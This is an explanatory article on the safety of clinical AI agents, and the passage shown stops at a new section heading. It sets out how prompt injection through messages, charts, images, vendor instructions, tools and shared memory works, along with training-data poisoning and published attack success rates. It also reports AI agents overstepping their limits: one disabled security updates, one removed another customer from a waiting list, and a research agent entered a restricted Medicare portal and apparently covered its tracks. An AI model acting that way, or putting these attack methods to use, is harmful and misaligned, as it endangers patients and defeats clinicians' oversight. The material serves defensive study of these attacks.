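# Safety of AI agents in clinical care: attacks, boundary violations and assurance

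## What is a clinical AI agent, and what can it reach?

An AI agent is a language model that chooses and carries out steps through software tools, whereas an ordinary chatbot only answers in text. A clinical AI agent does this in patient care, for a clinician or a patient. Hospitals and clinics use these agents to search records, draft notes and orders, answer messages and book appointments, and a few programmes let them renew prescriptions. An agent's safety depends on medical accuracy. It also depends on computer security, because the agent has permission to open and change records, and text from outside the clinic can alter how it uses that permission.

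On its own, a language model takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers turn it into an agent by surrounding it with ordinary software. This software gives the model standing instructions, which describe its job and limits, and material for the current task, such as a patient's message or a page of the chart. Together these form the context, which is everything the model has to work from when it produces its next output. The software also offers the model a list of tools and may keep a memory, which is text saved from earlier steps or sessions and later put back into the context. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, lists much the same parts: a model, tools, outside data sources, memory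 and planning.

The agent works in a loop. The model processes the context and produces a tool call, which is a request to outside software, such as opening a record or placing an order. The surrounding software runs the request and adds the result to the context. The model then uses the updated context to produce the next request, and continues until it gives a final answer or reaches a limit. Nobody writes out the sequence of requests in advance. A sentence the agent reads in a chart can therefore affect an order it places several steps later.

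The model can access patient records only through the agent's software, which uses an account the clinic has given it. The agent can reach no more than that account's permissions allow.

### The main kinds

Most of the data a clinical agent handles is in the electronic health record (EHR), the system that holds a patient's notes, results, medicines and orders. Nearly all of it is protected health information (PHI), meaning health information that can be tied to a person and that US privacy law protects.

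Patient-facing assistants answer questions, sort patients by urgency, register them and book appointments, by chat, by phone or through a patient portal. They read what the patient types or says and, if the clinic has connected them to it, part of that patient's record. They can change bookings, contact details and messages. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 32% of 2,203 surveyed US hospitals used a patient-facing chatbot. Of those hospitals, 83% got it only from sources other than the developer of their electronic health record (EHR) system.

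Scribes listen to everyone in the room during a consultation and draft the clinical note, which a clinician should check and sign. They are the most common use of generative AI in the same survey, at 73% of hospitals. A scribe is an agent in the strict sense only when it also looks things up in the chart, files entries or prepares orders by itself.

Agents inside the EHR can see the most patient information. *Oracle Health Clinical AI Agent for Nurses Expands Inpatient EHR Automation* (Pennic, 2026) describes a product that lets hospital nurses search the chart by voice, get summaries and enter bedside observations into the record. Stanford Health Care is piloting an agent that searches records and presents evidence for a treatment decision without waiting for the doctor to look for it, according to EMARKETER's *Agentic AI becomes top 2026 priority for providers, insurers*. *Prompt injection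 attacks* (Armitage, 2025), by a British GP, gives a general practice example of an agent that processes an incoming letter, arranges the tests it calls for and books the follow-up appointment. Such an agent reads text from outside the practice and acts on it within the practice's own systems.

Prescribing assistants have a narrower task but can harm patients more directly. They read a patient's medicines, allergies and test results, and they prepare a prescription or, in pilots that Utah has approved, renew or issue one. How much they can change depends on which steps require a clinician. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (Goh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sketches a discharge assistant that drafts instructions and prepares medication changes but cannot update the medication list until a clinician approves.

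These kinds overlap, and vendors use the word "agent" loosely, so a product's list of tools and permissions is a better guide to what it can do than its name.

### Why instructions and data run together

Prompt injection is text that a model treats as an instruction even though the person who wrote it had no authority to instruct the model. It is direct when the user types it. Goh and colleagues note that a user's message could override the safeguards of a poorly secured system and release other patients' data. It is indirect when it arrives in material the model reads, which in a hospital might be a note imported from elsewhere or a document from outside. The author of an indirect injection needs no account on the system or direct access to it.

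The weakness comes from the way language models process text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains it by comparison with an older attack on databases. In SQL injection, an attacker enters database commands in a field meant for ordinary data, such as a name, and the database runs them. Engineers can prevent this by having the program send the command and the data separately, so that the database engine can never interpret the data as a command.

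A language model has no built-in separation between instructions and data. The software joins the clinic's instructions, the patient's message and the letter from another hospital into one sequence of tokens, and the model predicts the next token from all of it. Developers can put markers around the letter to label it as data, but the markers are also tokens in that sequence. They can also train the model to give priority to the clinic's instructions, which makes it less likely to follow instructions in the letter but does not rule this out. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way that SQL injection is. That judgement is based on how present models work, and research on defences is active. Only testing can establish how often an injection succeeds against a given agent.

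Security engineers call a component with high privileges a "confused deputy" when someone with low privileges induces it to act for them. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and concludes that designers should assume a successful injection could do as much damage as giving the attacker direct access to the agent's tools. Under that assumption, an agent that can only read one patient's appointment times exposes very little, while one that can search a whole practice's records exposes all of them.

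The concern also applies outside medicine. Armitage recounts the 2025 discovery of a flaw called EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into office software. An attacker could send an email whose text led the assistant to send private information back to the attacker, without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft said it had fixed the flaw and that no customers were affected. Armitage worries that attackers could use the same route into a GP practice, which holds mental health, prescription and safeguarding records for thousands of people.

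### Harm without an attacker

Agents also cause harm when nobody is attacking them. A model may misread a dose, invent a result or rely on an out-of-date medicines list. People also make mistakes in setting agents up, so that software working normally ends up where it should not be. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that in 2024 a meeting assistant joined an online meeting of hospital physicians in Ontario through a recurring calendar invitation. It transcribed a discussion of seven patients and emailed a summary to all 65 people on the invitation, some of whom no longer worked at the hospital.

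An agent can also overstep while pursuing the task it was given. The Australian Signals Directorate uses the term specification gaming for behaviour that meets the letter of a goal but defeats its purpose. Its example is an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and turns off security updates to avoid restarts. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes a similar case from August 2026, in which an assistant booking gym classes for its user removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not approved this, and the agent could not undo it. In a clinic, the equivalent would be cancelling another patient's appointment.

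In a more serious case involving health data, an OpenAI research model entered a restricted statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026. Bettelheim says the agent was researching public spending data, and cites the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, as saying that the agent appeared to try to cover its tracks. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) adds that OpenAI did not tell the responsible agency until 10 September, and that OpenAI's own review found no evidence of access to individual patient records.

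A boundary violation is any access, disclosure, action or advice beyond what the agent was authorised to do, whether or not an attacker is involved. The Ontario email and the Medicare access are both boundary violations. A wrong dose in a draft the agent was allowed to write is not, although it may harm the patient more. Different causes of failure need different safeguards. A filter for malicious text will not catch a misread dose, and testing medical accuracy on clean records will not show how the agent responds to a planted instruction. Tight permissions help in all these cases because they limit what a failure can affect.

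### A refill request, step by step

Suppose a clinic uses an assistant to handle refill requests. A patient who takes lisinopril for high blood pressure writes through the portal that she has a week of tablets left. The assistant is allowed to read her chart, query a drug-interaction service, draft a renewal at the existing dose and write a note in the record. A clinician must sign the renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. The example is invented, but the division of work is typical of the systems described above.

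| Step | What enters the context | Who controls it | What the step can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the request | The message and any attachment | The patient, or anyone using her login | Nothing in the record, but it sets the task |
| Open the chart | Medicines, allergies, results, notes, letters | Clinic staff, laboratories, other hospitals, and the patient through forms and uploads | Nothing in the record, but it brings PHI into the context |
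| Check interactions | The service's answer | The company that runs the service | Nothing in the record, but her medicines list may leave the clinic |
| Draft the renewal | Everything gathered so far | All of the people and organisations above | A pending order: drug, dose, quantity, pharmacy |
| Write the note | Everything gathered so far, and the draft | All of the people and organisations above | The lasting record, which staff and other agents will read |

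Suppose also that a heart clinic started her on spironolactone two weeks ago and sent a letter saying so. Spironolactone taken with lisinopril can raise blood potassium to a dangerous level, so the renewal should wait until a clinician has looked at a recent blood test. If all goes well, the assistant finds the letter, the interaction service returns a warning, and the clinician receives the draft with the warning attached.

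The assistant could make an ordinary mistake by checking only the medicines list, which doesn't yet include the new drug, and reporting no interactions. An attacker outside the clinic could try to influence the draft by getting text into a letter that the chart imports. The assistant would overstep if it found no recent potassium result and ordered a blood test itself to complete the refill. Nobody authorised that order, but it would go through because the clinic gave the assistant a general account that happens to allow it.

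The assistant writes both the draft prescription and its explanation, so the clinician's signature protects the prescription only to the extent that the clinician looks beyond them. In this clinic, the note doesn't require a signature. The assistant reads the note in the chart when the patient requests her next refill, so an error or a planted instruction can remain after the request that introduced it.

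### How widely clinics use them

The most quoted figures on agents come from a survey of 250 US healthcare leaders responsible for identity security and AI strategy. *Imprivata Report Reveals 72% of Healthcare Organizations Run Unapproved AI* (Pennic, 2026) reports that 28% of organisations had agentic AI in production, another 44% were piloting or testing it, and agents took part in 33% of clinical workflows. The research firm Vanson Bourne did the interviewing, but the security vendor Imprivata paid for the survey. Imprivata sells access management for AI agents in healthcare, so it has a commercial interest in a finding that agents are widespread and poorly governed.

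Other counts are far lower. Becker's Hospital Review's *Where healthcare is really using AI in 2025* reports that of more than 3,000 respondents to KLAS Research, a firm that studies health technology, 17 mentioned agentic AI and one organisation reported using it. *Four Digital Transformation Lessons for Healthcare Agentic AI* (McHugh and Higley, 2026) cites a December 2025 Microsoft study that found 3% of health system leaders actively deploying agents and about 75% occupied with pilots and exploration. Both counts are older than the Imprivata survey, and use has surely grown since, but a rise from 3% to 28% in under a year would be remarkable. Part of the gap probably comes from who answered and what they counted as an agent, so the 28% is best taken as a high estimate.

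Independent figures are firmer for generative AI as a whole. Richwine and colleagues, who work at the US government's health IT office and two universities, found it in 77% of hospitals between April and October 2025, more than double the 2024 rate, and found it integrated with the EHR in 61%. Their survey did not ask about agents, so these figures describe only the setting into which agents are being introduced. Smaller organisations are further behind. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which charts US Census Bureau data, puts AI use among all health care and social assistance businesses at 27.6% in early October 2026, up from 18.1% the previous November.

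Doctors have adopted AI faster than many of their employers. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) found that over 80% of 1,692 physicians used AI professionally, mostly for documentation and summaries. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that by November, more than half of physicians surveyed by Doximity, an online network for doctors, said they used AI daily.

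Some of this use is unapproved. In the Imprivata survey, 72% of leaders said that staff deploy AI tools or agents without formal IT approval "at least occasionally". That figure includes chatbots and rare cases, so it does not show how many organisations have unapproved agents in patient care. *Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care* (Petersson and Holmén, 2026) offers independent evidence on why unapproved use happens, though not on how often, from free-text answers in a survey of 357 Swedish physicians. The survey took place in the winter of 2023–24, before agents were common. Doctors said they used unauthorised tools for second opinions on rare cases, for paperwork and for keeping up with research, often because the hospital's own systems did not meet the need. The same motives would apply to agents, but an agent connected to a doctor's account can act with that doctor's access, and a hospital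 cannot restrict or monitor an agent it does not know about.

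## Where can an attack enter?

The attack surface of a clinical AI agent is every place where an outsider can influence what the agent reads, remembers or does. In the refill example, the patient, the heart clinic and the drug-interaction service could each put text into the assistant's context. An attacker could also use images, the vendor's software, the agent's saved memory or the model's training data. These entry points differ most in who can write to them and how long planted material keeps working.

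| Entry point | Who can write to it | What the agent does with it | How long the effect can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's message | The patient, or anyone using the login | Takes it as the task | One conversation, unless the agent saves something |
| Letters and notes | Staff, other hospitals, laboratories, patients through forms | Reads them as the patient's history | As long as the entry stays in the chart |
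| Guidelines and web pages | Editors and publishers; on the open web, anyone | Uses them as medical authority | Until someone corrects or removes the page |
| Medical images | Imaging centres, and anyone who can alter a file on its way to the model | Describes them or looks for disease | One reading, or longer if the result enters the chart |
| Software between user and model | The vendor, its suppliers, makers of browser extensions | Receives instructions the user cannot see | Until someone changes the software |
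| Long-term memory | Any user whose requests the agent saves | Reuses old entries as examples | Until someone deletes the entry |
| Connected tools and other agents | The companies that run them, and anyone who can influence their output | Adds their answers to its context | One task, or longer if the agent saves the result |
| Training data | People who contribute data, and whoever trains or distributes the model | Learns from it before deployment | Until someone retrains or replaces the model |

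### Messages and documents

The patient's message is the easiest place for an attacker to insert instructions, and the model treats it as the request to carry out. *MPIB* (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026), a set of medical test cases, puts malicious instructions either in the user's question or in a document the software retrieved. Across 13 models, 64% to 99% of the cases with a malicious question and 2% to 64% of those with a malicious document led to severely harmful answers. The two groups used different medical questions, and the scoring raised both ranges by counting unreadable verdicts from the judging model as harmful.

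The person who types a malicious instruction usually also receives the answer, so the danger to other patients depends on the agent's permissions. An agent that can renew prescriptions could supply a drug that the sender wants to misuse or sell. Patients also paste text from websites and other chatbots, so a message can contain an instruction that the patient did not write or notice.

Letters and notes reach the model as medical history, and a false statement in them can do harm without giving any instruction. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a February 2026 study in which researchers added one fabricated recommendation to real hospital discharge summaries. Several models treated unsafe home-care advice for patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus as ordinary guidance. According to Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate*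 (2026), the 20 models in the study accepted misinformation more often from realistic discharge notes than from social media conversations. A filter that looks for commands would miss the false sentence because it has the same form as the true ones around it.

Many agents also retrieve material from outside the chart. The software searches a guideline library or the web and adds the best-matching passages to the context, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation. Lee and colleagues began every test of this route with the poisoned document already in the context. Their figures therefore give only the second factor in the overall risk:

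P(harm) = P(the software retrieves the poisoned document) × P(harm, given that it does)

A hospital can reduce the risk of tampering with its guideline library by letting only a few named editors change it, but it has no such control over the open web. A poisoned guideline can affect every patient whose question leads the agent to retrieve it, whereas a false note usually affects only one patient at first.

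Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging Cyber Attack Risks of Medical AI Agents*, tested web-searching agents on simulated pages in a closed environment. The agents passed on planted false information in 30% to 90% of tests, depending on the model. Llama 3.2 had the lowest rate, which Qiu and colleagues attribute to its being worse at following instructions in general. A low attack success rate may therefore mean only that a model is less capable.

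### Images and video

Text inside an image can also reach a model. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) gave the first substantial evidence of this in medicine. The researchers took images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers, three each from CT, MRI, ultrasound, endoscopy, skin photography and tissue slides. They had four models describe the images with and without an added instruction to overlook the tumour. They placed the instruction in the accompanying text, in the image itself or in the image shown just before it, and made some versions too faint or small for a person to notice easily.

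The models missed between 17% and 41% of the tumours without the attack, and between 57% and 92% over 594 attacks. GPT-4o's miss rate rose from 22% to 89%. Instructions in the preceding image were less effective overall but sometimes worked, so one altered file can affect how a model reads the next. Hospitals often receive scans from outside radiology practices on discs or through shared servers, so an attacker could alter them before they arrive. Clusmann and colleagues add that a malicious browser extension could change what a doctor submits to a model.

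The models in that study are now outdated, but their successors did not do clearly better. Shiroshima and Takemoto (2025), in *Adversarial vulnerability assessment of vision language models for healthcare*, also used 18 cancer cases, three for each type of image. Prompt injection succeeded in 38% of tests against MedGemma, Google's medical model, 48% against Claude 4 Sonnet, 57% against GPT-5 and 69% against Claude 4.1 Opus. They suggest that medical training improves resistance, but a single medical model is weak evidence for that. In a different test, the researchers used full access to MedGemma to make small changes to the image, and these attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time. Google publishes MedGemma's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so an outside attacker could have the same access.

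With video, the effect of false text also depends on how long it stays on screen. Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, tested four models on 100 clips of operations and endoscopies. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most resistant, but its accuracy still fell from 80% to 71% when false text appeared briefly at the start of a clip, and to 50% when it stayed throughout. False text could hide a real bleed or cause a false alarm. On clips without bleeding, Qwen 2.5-VL's accuracy fell from 70% to 3%. Zhang and colleagues think an attacker would most likely insert the text at the connection between the endoscopy equipment and the model. The surgeon can still see the operation directly, which limits the harm unless they rely on the model to notice things that are easy to miss.

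### Software, tools and other agents

An attack can enter through the standing instructions that a vendor's software gives the model, which clinicians usually cannot see. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) tampered with such instructions and tested the effect using hospital notes from the MIMIC-III research database. GPT-4o's rate of recommending a Covid-19 vaccine fell from 88% of patients to 6%, and its rate of recommending a dangerous drug combination rose from 1% to 61%.

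When an attacker has changed the vendor's instructions, a model that follows them is doing roughly what its developers built it to do. Training the model to rank those instructions above a patient's message or a letter would not help. The hospital has to know who can change the instructions and when they were last changed. Until someone finds the attacker's change, it affects every user of the product, and the model gives plausible medical reasons for its answers.

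Connected tools, like documents, add text to the agent's context, so a false answer from a drug-interaction service may lead the agent to prepare an unsafe prescription. Tools can also allow harmful text to cause harmful actions. In tests by Qiu and colleagues, the agents had a browser and an email tool, and text on a web page could make them email a user's earlier conversations to the attacker. An agent that could not send messages would have disclosed nothing by reading the page.

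Some experimental systems have several AI agents discuss a case before they decide, so that one might catch another's mistake. *The Model Knows Better* (Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner, 2026) tested two such systems by adding a single passage to the patient's record. The attack changed a correct answer to the attacker's choice in up to 61% of cases. Discussion reduced the success rate somewhat in one system and increased it in another set-up.

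A team of agents is vulnerable when all of them read the same record. In one system built on Llama 3.3, most of the agents agreed on a wrong answer in about a fifth of cases without an attack and in almost two thirds with one. Agreement among agents is weak evidence that an answer is correct when none of them has seen a clean copy of the record. The tests used medical questions rather than live patients, and Sakib and colleagues did not study how the attack passage would get into the record.

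### Long-term memory

An agent's memory can let one user's request affect another user's answer days later. Dong and colleagues showed this in 2025 with an attack called MINJA, which needs only ordinary user access. The attacker sends requests that cause the agent to save a false entry, and the agent later retrieves that entry as an example when someone else asks a similar question. Under ideal conditions, the attack planted its entries more than 95% of the time and produced the intended wrong answer in over 70% of tests on most datasets.

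Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested the attack under more realistic conditions in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*. Their agent answered questions about patient records from MIMIC-III, and all the staff shared one memory. The attack was meant to make a question about one patient return another patient's data, which in a hospital could lead to the wrong treatment. The team tried 50 versions of the attack, first on an empty memory and then on one that held six genuine entries, two of them about the targeted patient.

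| Memory before the attack | Entries retrieved per question | Attack success, GPT-4o-mini | Attack success, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 3 | 62% | 53% |
| Six genuine entries | 3 | 6–7% | 0% |
| Six genuine entries | 5 | 20% | 13% |
| Six genuine entries | 10 | 38% | 27% |

The software compared each new question with old requests letter by letter and retrieved the closest matches. Genuine entries protected the agent because a genuine request about the patient usually matched better than the attacker's, which also named a second patient. Retrieving more entries weakened this protection because the results again included poisoned ones. Sending four attack messages instead of two made no significant difference.

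Sunil and colleagues conclude, plausibly, that the attack would be very hard against a real hospital system with millions of records, but their experiment used only one pair of patients and one question. The memory is protected by genuine entries that resemble the next question more closely than the poisoned one does, not by its size. A patient about whom staff have asked little may have few such entries. The Llama agent also accepted nearly all the poisoned entries, even when none of them changed its answer. They could stay in memory unnoticed until someone raised the number of entries the software retrieves.

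In the defences tested, one AI check screened requests and answers, and a further check gave each possible memory entry a trust score between 0 and 1. With GPT-4o-mini, the system rejected all 23 entries that reached the scoring stage, including harmless ones. This kept harmful entries out of the memory but left it empty, so the agent lost whatever benefit memory was supposed to bring.

With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the system accepted 82 of 151 entries, 54 of them poisoned, and gave all 82 a perfect score. The defence's later check, which ignores low-scoring entries at retrieval, would therefore have removed none of them. The scores relied partly on comparing the agent's answers with the dataset's correct ones. A working clinic has no such answer key, so the defence might do worse there.

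### Training and fine-tuning data

An attacker can corrupt a model's training data without reaching the clinic. The most practical route is fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples, because many developers adapt models this way. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned one version of GPT-4o on clean answers to hospital notes and another on poisoned answers. The clean version recommended the Covid-19 vaccine for 99.5% of test patients, and the poisoned version for 20%. Poisoning also raised recommendations of a dangerous drug combination from 0.5% to 60% and made the model suggest many more unnecessary scans.

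Ordinary tests of medical knowledge would probably have missed the change. Yang and colleagues compared clean and poisoned versions on three sets of medical questions for each of three tasks. In eight of the nine comparisons, the poisoned version scored above the clean one or within four points of it. In the ninth, it scored 6.5 points lower, which a careful buyer might notice but could easily attribute to something else.

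It is less clear how much bad data an attacker needs. In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, Abtahi (2026) reviews 41 security studies and concludes that 100 to 500 poisoned examples can be enough, however large the dataset is. Yang and colleagues had to poison a substantial share of the examples, and the effect grew with that share. The two findings probably concern different attacks. Most of the rates Abtahi collects are for hidden triggers, which make the model misbehave only when the input contains a feature the attacker has chosen. Yang and colleagues changed the model's advice for patients in general, which takes more retraining.

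Abtahi also describes eight scenarios for how poisoning might happen in healthcare. In one, an insider adds poisoned images to the hospital archive that supplies a pneumonia detector's retraining data. In another, a corrupted model from a single supplier reaches many hospitals. All eight are hypothetical, and the estimate that detection would commonly take 6 to 12 months is expert judgement. The scenarios show that many people have the necessary access through their normal work, including radiology technicians, pathology staff and data analysts.

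Hospitals that run a model on their own computers to protect privacy often start with one that anyone can download. Goh and colleagues warn that someone may have altered such a model before the hospital obtained it. They cite research by the AI company Anthropic in which hidden behaviour survived the usual safety training, so a hospital cannot assume that its own fine-tuning will remove such behaviour.

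### One chart, many authors

A patient's chart can carry planted text, as email and office documents can, but it has more authors and stays in use longer. Nurses, doctors, laboratories, other hospitals and patients all add to it, and increasingly so do AI scribes. Few of them can check what the others wrote, and later readers have to rely on it because they cannot repeat every test and interview. Clinicians also copy text from earlier notes into new ones, so correcting the original entry may leave several copies uncorrected.

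Harmful AI output can enter patient records under ordinary supervision, even without an attacker. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports on an AI adviser built into the records system of 16 primary care clinics in Kenya in 2024. Physicians who reviewed 1,469 records found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of them, and 67 of those recommendations appeared in the final documentation. In 118 cases, the tool fully removed a risk present in the clinician's first notes. But clinicians let through more than half of the harmful advice they could have rejected, and they may do no better with advice that an attacker has planted.

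In one of Abtahi's scenarios, people give invented histories at ordinary appointments, an AI scribe records them accurately, and the health system later trains other AI tools on the notes. Abtahi rates confidence in this scenario as low and knows of no precedent. The scenario is still useful because no step involves breaking into a computer. Each visit looks genuine, and spotting the pattern would require comparing many patients' records, which privacy rules make difficult but not impossible.

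False entries can also spread between organisations. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) includes examples of clinicians asking a record-reading model to summarise the reason for a referral and to fill in questionnaires from the chart. One clinician told the model to use only notes by physicians and advanced practice providers, such as nurse practitioners. That restriction does not help if a physician has already copied the false statement into a note. Once the summary reaches another hospital, the same error is in both charts, so a doctor will not find it by comparing them.

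## How often do attacks succeed in published tests?

Published tests of medical AI report attack success rates from 0% to 100%. The attack success rate is the share of test runs in which an attack produced the unsafe result that the testers had defined:

attack success rate = attacked runs with the unsafe result ÷ all attacked runs

Testers decide what the attacker can change, which results count as unsafe and which model to attack, and each choice can change the attack success rate by tens of percentage points. The chance that a patient will be harmed depends not only on this rate but also on how often attackers try, whether they can get the access the testers gave them, and whether a clinician notices the result.

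### What counts as success

Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *MedMisBench*, added a false sentence supporting a wrong answer to multiple-choice medical questions and tested 11 model configurations. They counted only questions that a model had first answered correctly, to exclude errors it would have made anyway. On average, 51.5% of these correct answers became wrong, and 45.4% changed to the specific wrong answer that the false sentence supported.

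In another version, the models saw a true statement supporting the right answer as well as false ones supporting each wrong answer. The attack success rate fell to 18.7%. Average accuracy was 70.5%, almost the same as the 71.1% without any added text, because the true statements also corrected some wrong answers. A hospital that compared only accuracy would miss the harm from the false statements.

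Some of the changed answers may be defensible. Clinicians and clinical researchers reviewed a sample of the questions with the false sentence added, and judged the original answer still correct in 84% of their reviews.

The content and claimed source of the false text also affect how often a model accepts it. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026) tested three models on 8,627 of the same questions. GPT-5.4 chose the false option 21% of the time when the added sentence gave invented evidence for it, and 49% of the time when the sentence just asserted that it was correct. Crediting the assertion to a medical authority made the model choose that option more often by 71 percentage points, compared with 4 points for an assertion credited to the patient. The same model could therefore look robust in a test that uses patients'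 claims and weak in one that uses guidelines or discharge notes.

### When the attacker can rewrite messages

Some of the highest rates come from *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, *JAMA Network Open*, December 2025). The researchers simulated conversations between patients and three lightweight commercial models, which they chose because clinics with few resources often use such models. The 12 scenarios included red ginseng for a patient with rectal bleeding, the opioid oxycodone for a headache, and thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, for nausea in pregnancy.

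Each conversation had six turns. The attacker's text appeared in the third, when the patient asked for treatment. It either used the patient's details to make the target drug seem suitable or cited invented research and guidelines. The attack counted as successful if the model recommended the unsafe treatment at the fourth turn. The patient then asked about safety, and the researchers checked whether the model still recommended the treatment at the sixth turn. They ran every scenario three times per model with the attack and three times without it, giving 108 attacked conversations and 108 controls.

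| Model | Unsafe recommendation at turn 4 | Unsafe recommendation at turn 6 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36 of 36 | 30 of 36 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 36 of 36 | 31 of 36 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 30 of 36 | 14 of 36 |
| All three | 102 of 108 (94.4%) | 75 of 108 (69.4%) |

In the controls, the models made an unsafe recommendation at the fourth turn in 4 of 108 conversations (3.7%), so the attack clearly caused almost all the unsafe advice at that point. The evidence that the effect persists is weaker for opioids, because some of the later unsafe advice would probably have appeared without an attacker. At the sixth turn, half of the attacked opioid conversations still contained an unsafe recommendation, but so did 28% of the controls, although the advice in the controls was milder.

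The study's counts of attacked runs by level of harm are inconsistent. It lists five scenarios at the extremely high level and four at the high level, which at nine attacked runs each makes 45 and 36 runs. The results instead give 36 and 45, with success rates of 91.7% for extremely high harm and 93.3% for high harm. All six failed attacks were on Claude 3 Haiku, three in the thalidomide scenario and three in the two cough scenarios. Using the listed levels, the rates would be 42 of 45 (93.3%) for extremely high harm and 33 of 36 (91.7%) for high harm. The discrepancy therefore changes each rate by less than two points and leaves the overall 94.4% unchanged. The control figures are also inconsistent, because the breakdown by scenario type contains one unsafe answer rather than four.

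The attacker's assumed access is a much bigger limitation. Lee and colleagues inserted the malicious text into the patient's message before it reached the model. In practice, an attacker would need to control something between the patient and the model, such as a browser extension or the vendor's software. The 94.4% figure applies only after the attacker has that control, and the study did not measure how often anyone could get it. Such an attacker might also be able to change the answer on the patient's screen, in which case a more resistant model would not help.

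The study does not show what would happen if the same text arrived in a letter or a chart, although its discussion raises the same concern about those routes. The models also had no tools, and no clinician checked their advice. That may well be true for a patient who asks a chatbot for advice at home, but in a clinic, a prescriber and a pharmacist would still have to approve the thalidomide recommendation.

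### What five runs can show

In October 2025, Lee and colleagues tried a refined attack on three flagship models, using only the thalidomide scenario. This time the hidden text entered with the patient's first message. The attack succeeded in all five runs against GPT-5, all five against Gemini 2.5 Pro and four of five against Claude 4.5 Sonnet. In the other run, Claude began to use the injected content and then corrected itself. No model recommended thalidomide in any of its five control runs.

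Five successes out of five do not establish a rate of 100%. If the true rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of five successes is *p*⁵. The usual 95% confidence interval excludes values of *p* that would make such a result less than 2.5% likely:

*p*⁵ = 0.025, so *p* ≈ 0.48

Five successes in five attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 48%, and four in five with anything from about 28% to over 99%. These runs are therefore not good evidence that Claude was safer than the other two. Raising the lower limit to 95% would take 72 successes in a row.

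The same arithmetic applies to the controls, where zero out of five is compatible with a true rate of up to 52%. Even so, if the attack made no difference, a split of five out of five against zero out of five would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The follow-up shows that the attack can work on each of the flagship models, but not how often it would work.

The main experiment gives a tighter estimate. If all 108 runs were independent, the 94.4% would have an interval of about 88% to 98%. But each model ran each scenario three times and would tend to respond similarly, so the real uncertainty is somewhat greater. The interval also covers only chance variation in these 12 scenarios, which the researchers chose to be dangerous, and not the range of questions that patients ask.

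### Who judges the harm

Free-text advice is harder to mark than multiple-choice answers, so MPIB, a benchmark that first appeared in February 2026, uses a language model as the judge. Its creators, Lee and colleagues, are a different group from the one behind the *JAMA Network Open* study. Most of the benchmark's 9,697 cases are ordinary or ambiguous questions included for comparison. A malicious instruction appears in the user's question in 644 cases and in a retrieved document in 582. The published rates come from a held-out test set, with 67 attacks through the question and 64 through a document for each model.

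The judge, Qwen-2.5-72B, scores each answer from 0 (safe) to 4 (critical or catastrophic). The attack success rate is the share of answers that score 2 or more, and the clinical harm event rate is the share that score 3 or more. Because both rates are cut-offs on the same scale of harm, MPIB separates moderate from severe harm but does not count clinical harm separately from obedience to the injected text.

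The attack success rate in MPIB cannot be read as the share of answers that followed the attacker, because the judge can also rate refusals as harmful. In a small additional check in July 2026, the judge labelled 52 of GPT-5.5's 64 answers to poisoned documents (81%) as refusals and rated 26 (41%) as at least moderately harmful, so at least 14 answers were both. The two labels need not conflict, because a refusal can leave someone without advice they need.

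The choice of cut-off can change the conclusion about attacks that use poisoned documents. When Qwen-2.5-72B was the model under attack, 53% of its answers reached the moderate level but only 8% reached the severe level. The rates for malicious questions were much closer, at 78% and 66%.

The judge returned a usable verdict only 73% of the time, and MPIB counted the remaining cases as harmful. The highest severe-harm rate among models without added defences was 98.5%, for the older medical model Meditron-7B when the malicious text was in the question. Most of that rate comes from the counting rule. Comparing the published versions of this rate shows that the judge gave usable verdicts on only 8 of the 67 answers and rated 7 of them severely harmful, while the other 59 count as harmful only because of the rule. The rule matters far less for Qwen-2.5-72B, where counting only usable verdicts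 lowers the rate from 66% to 60%.

Changing the judge matters even more. When Qwen-2.5-72B answered malicious questions, the main judge found severe harm in 60% of the answers it could score. Two other judges, a smaller Qwen model and Mixtral, found none. Another judge, Llama-3.1-70B, ranked the tested models in much the same order as the main judge, which supports using MPIB to compare models. Two physicians who rated 300 answers agreed 97% of the time on whether the harm was severe. This shows that doctors can apply the scale consistently, but it doesn't show that the AI judge agrees with them.

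Sakib and colleagues later ran the 582 poisoned-document cases with newer models and a newer judge. They found at least moderate harm in 27% to 33% of answers, compared with 53% to 92% in the original tests. Because the judge also changed, the lower rates do not show that the newer models are safer.

### When the agent can act

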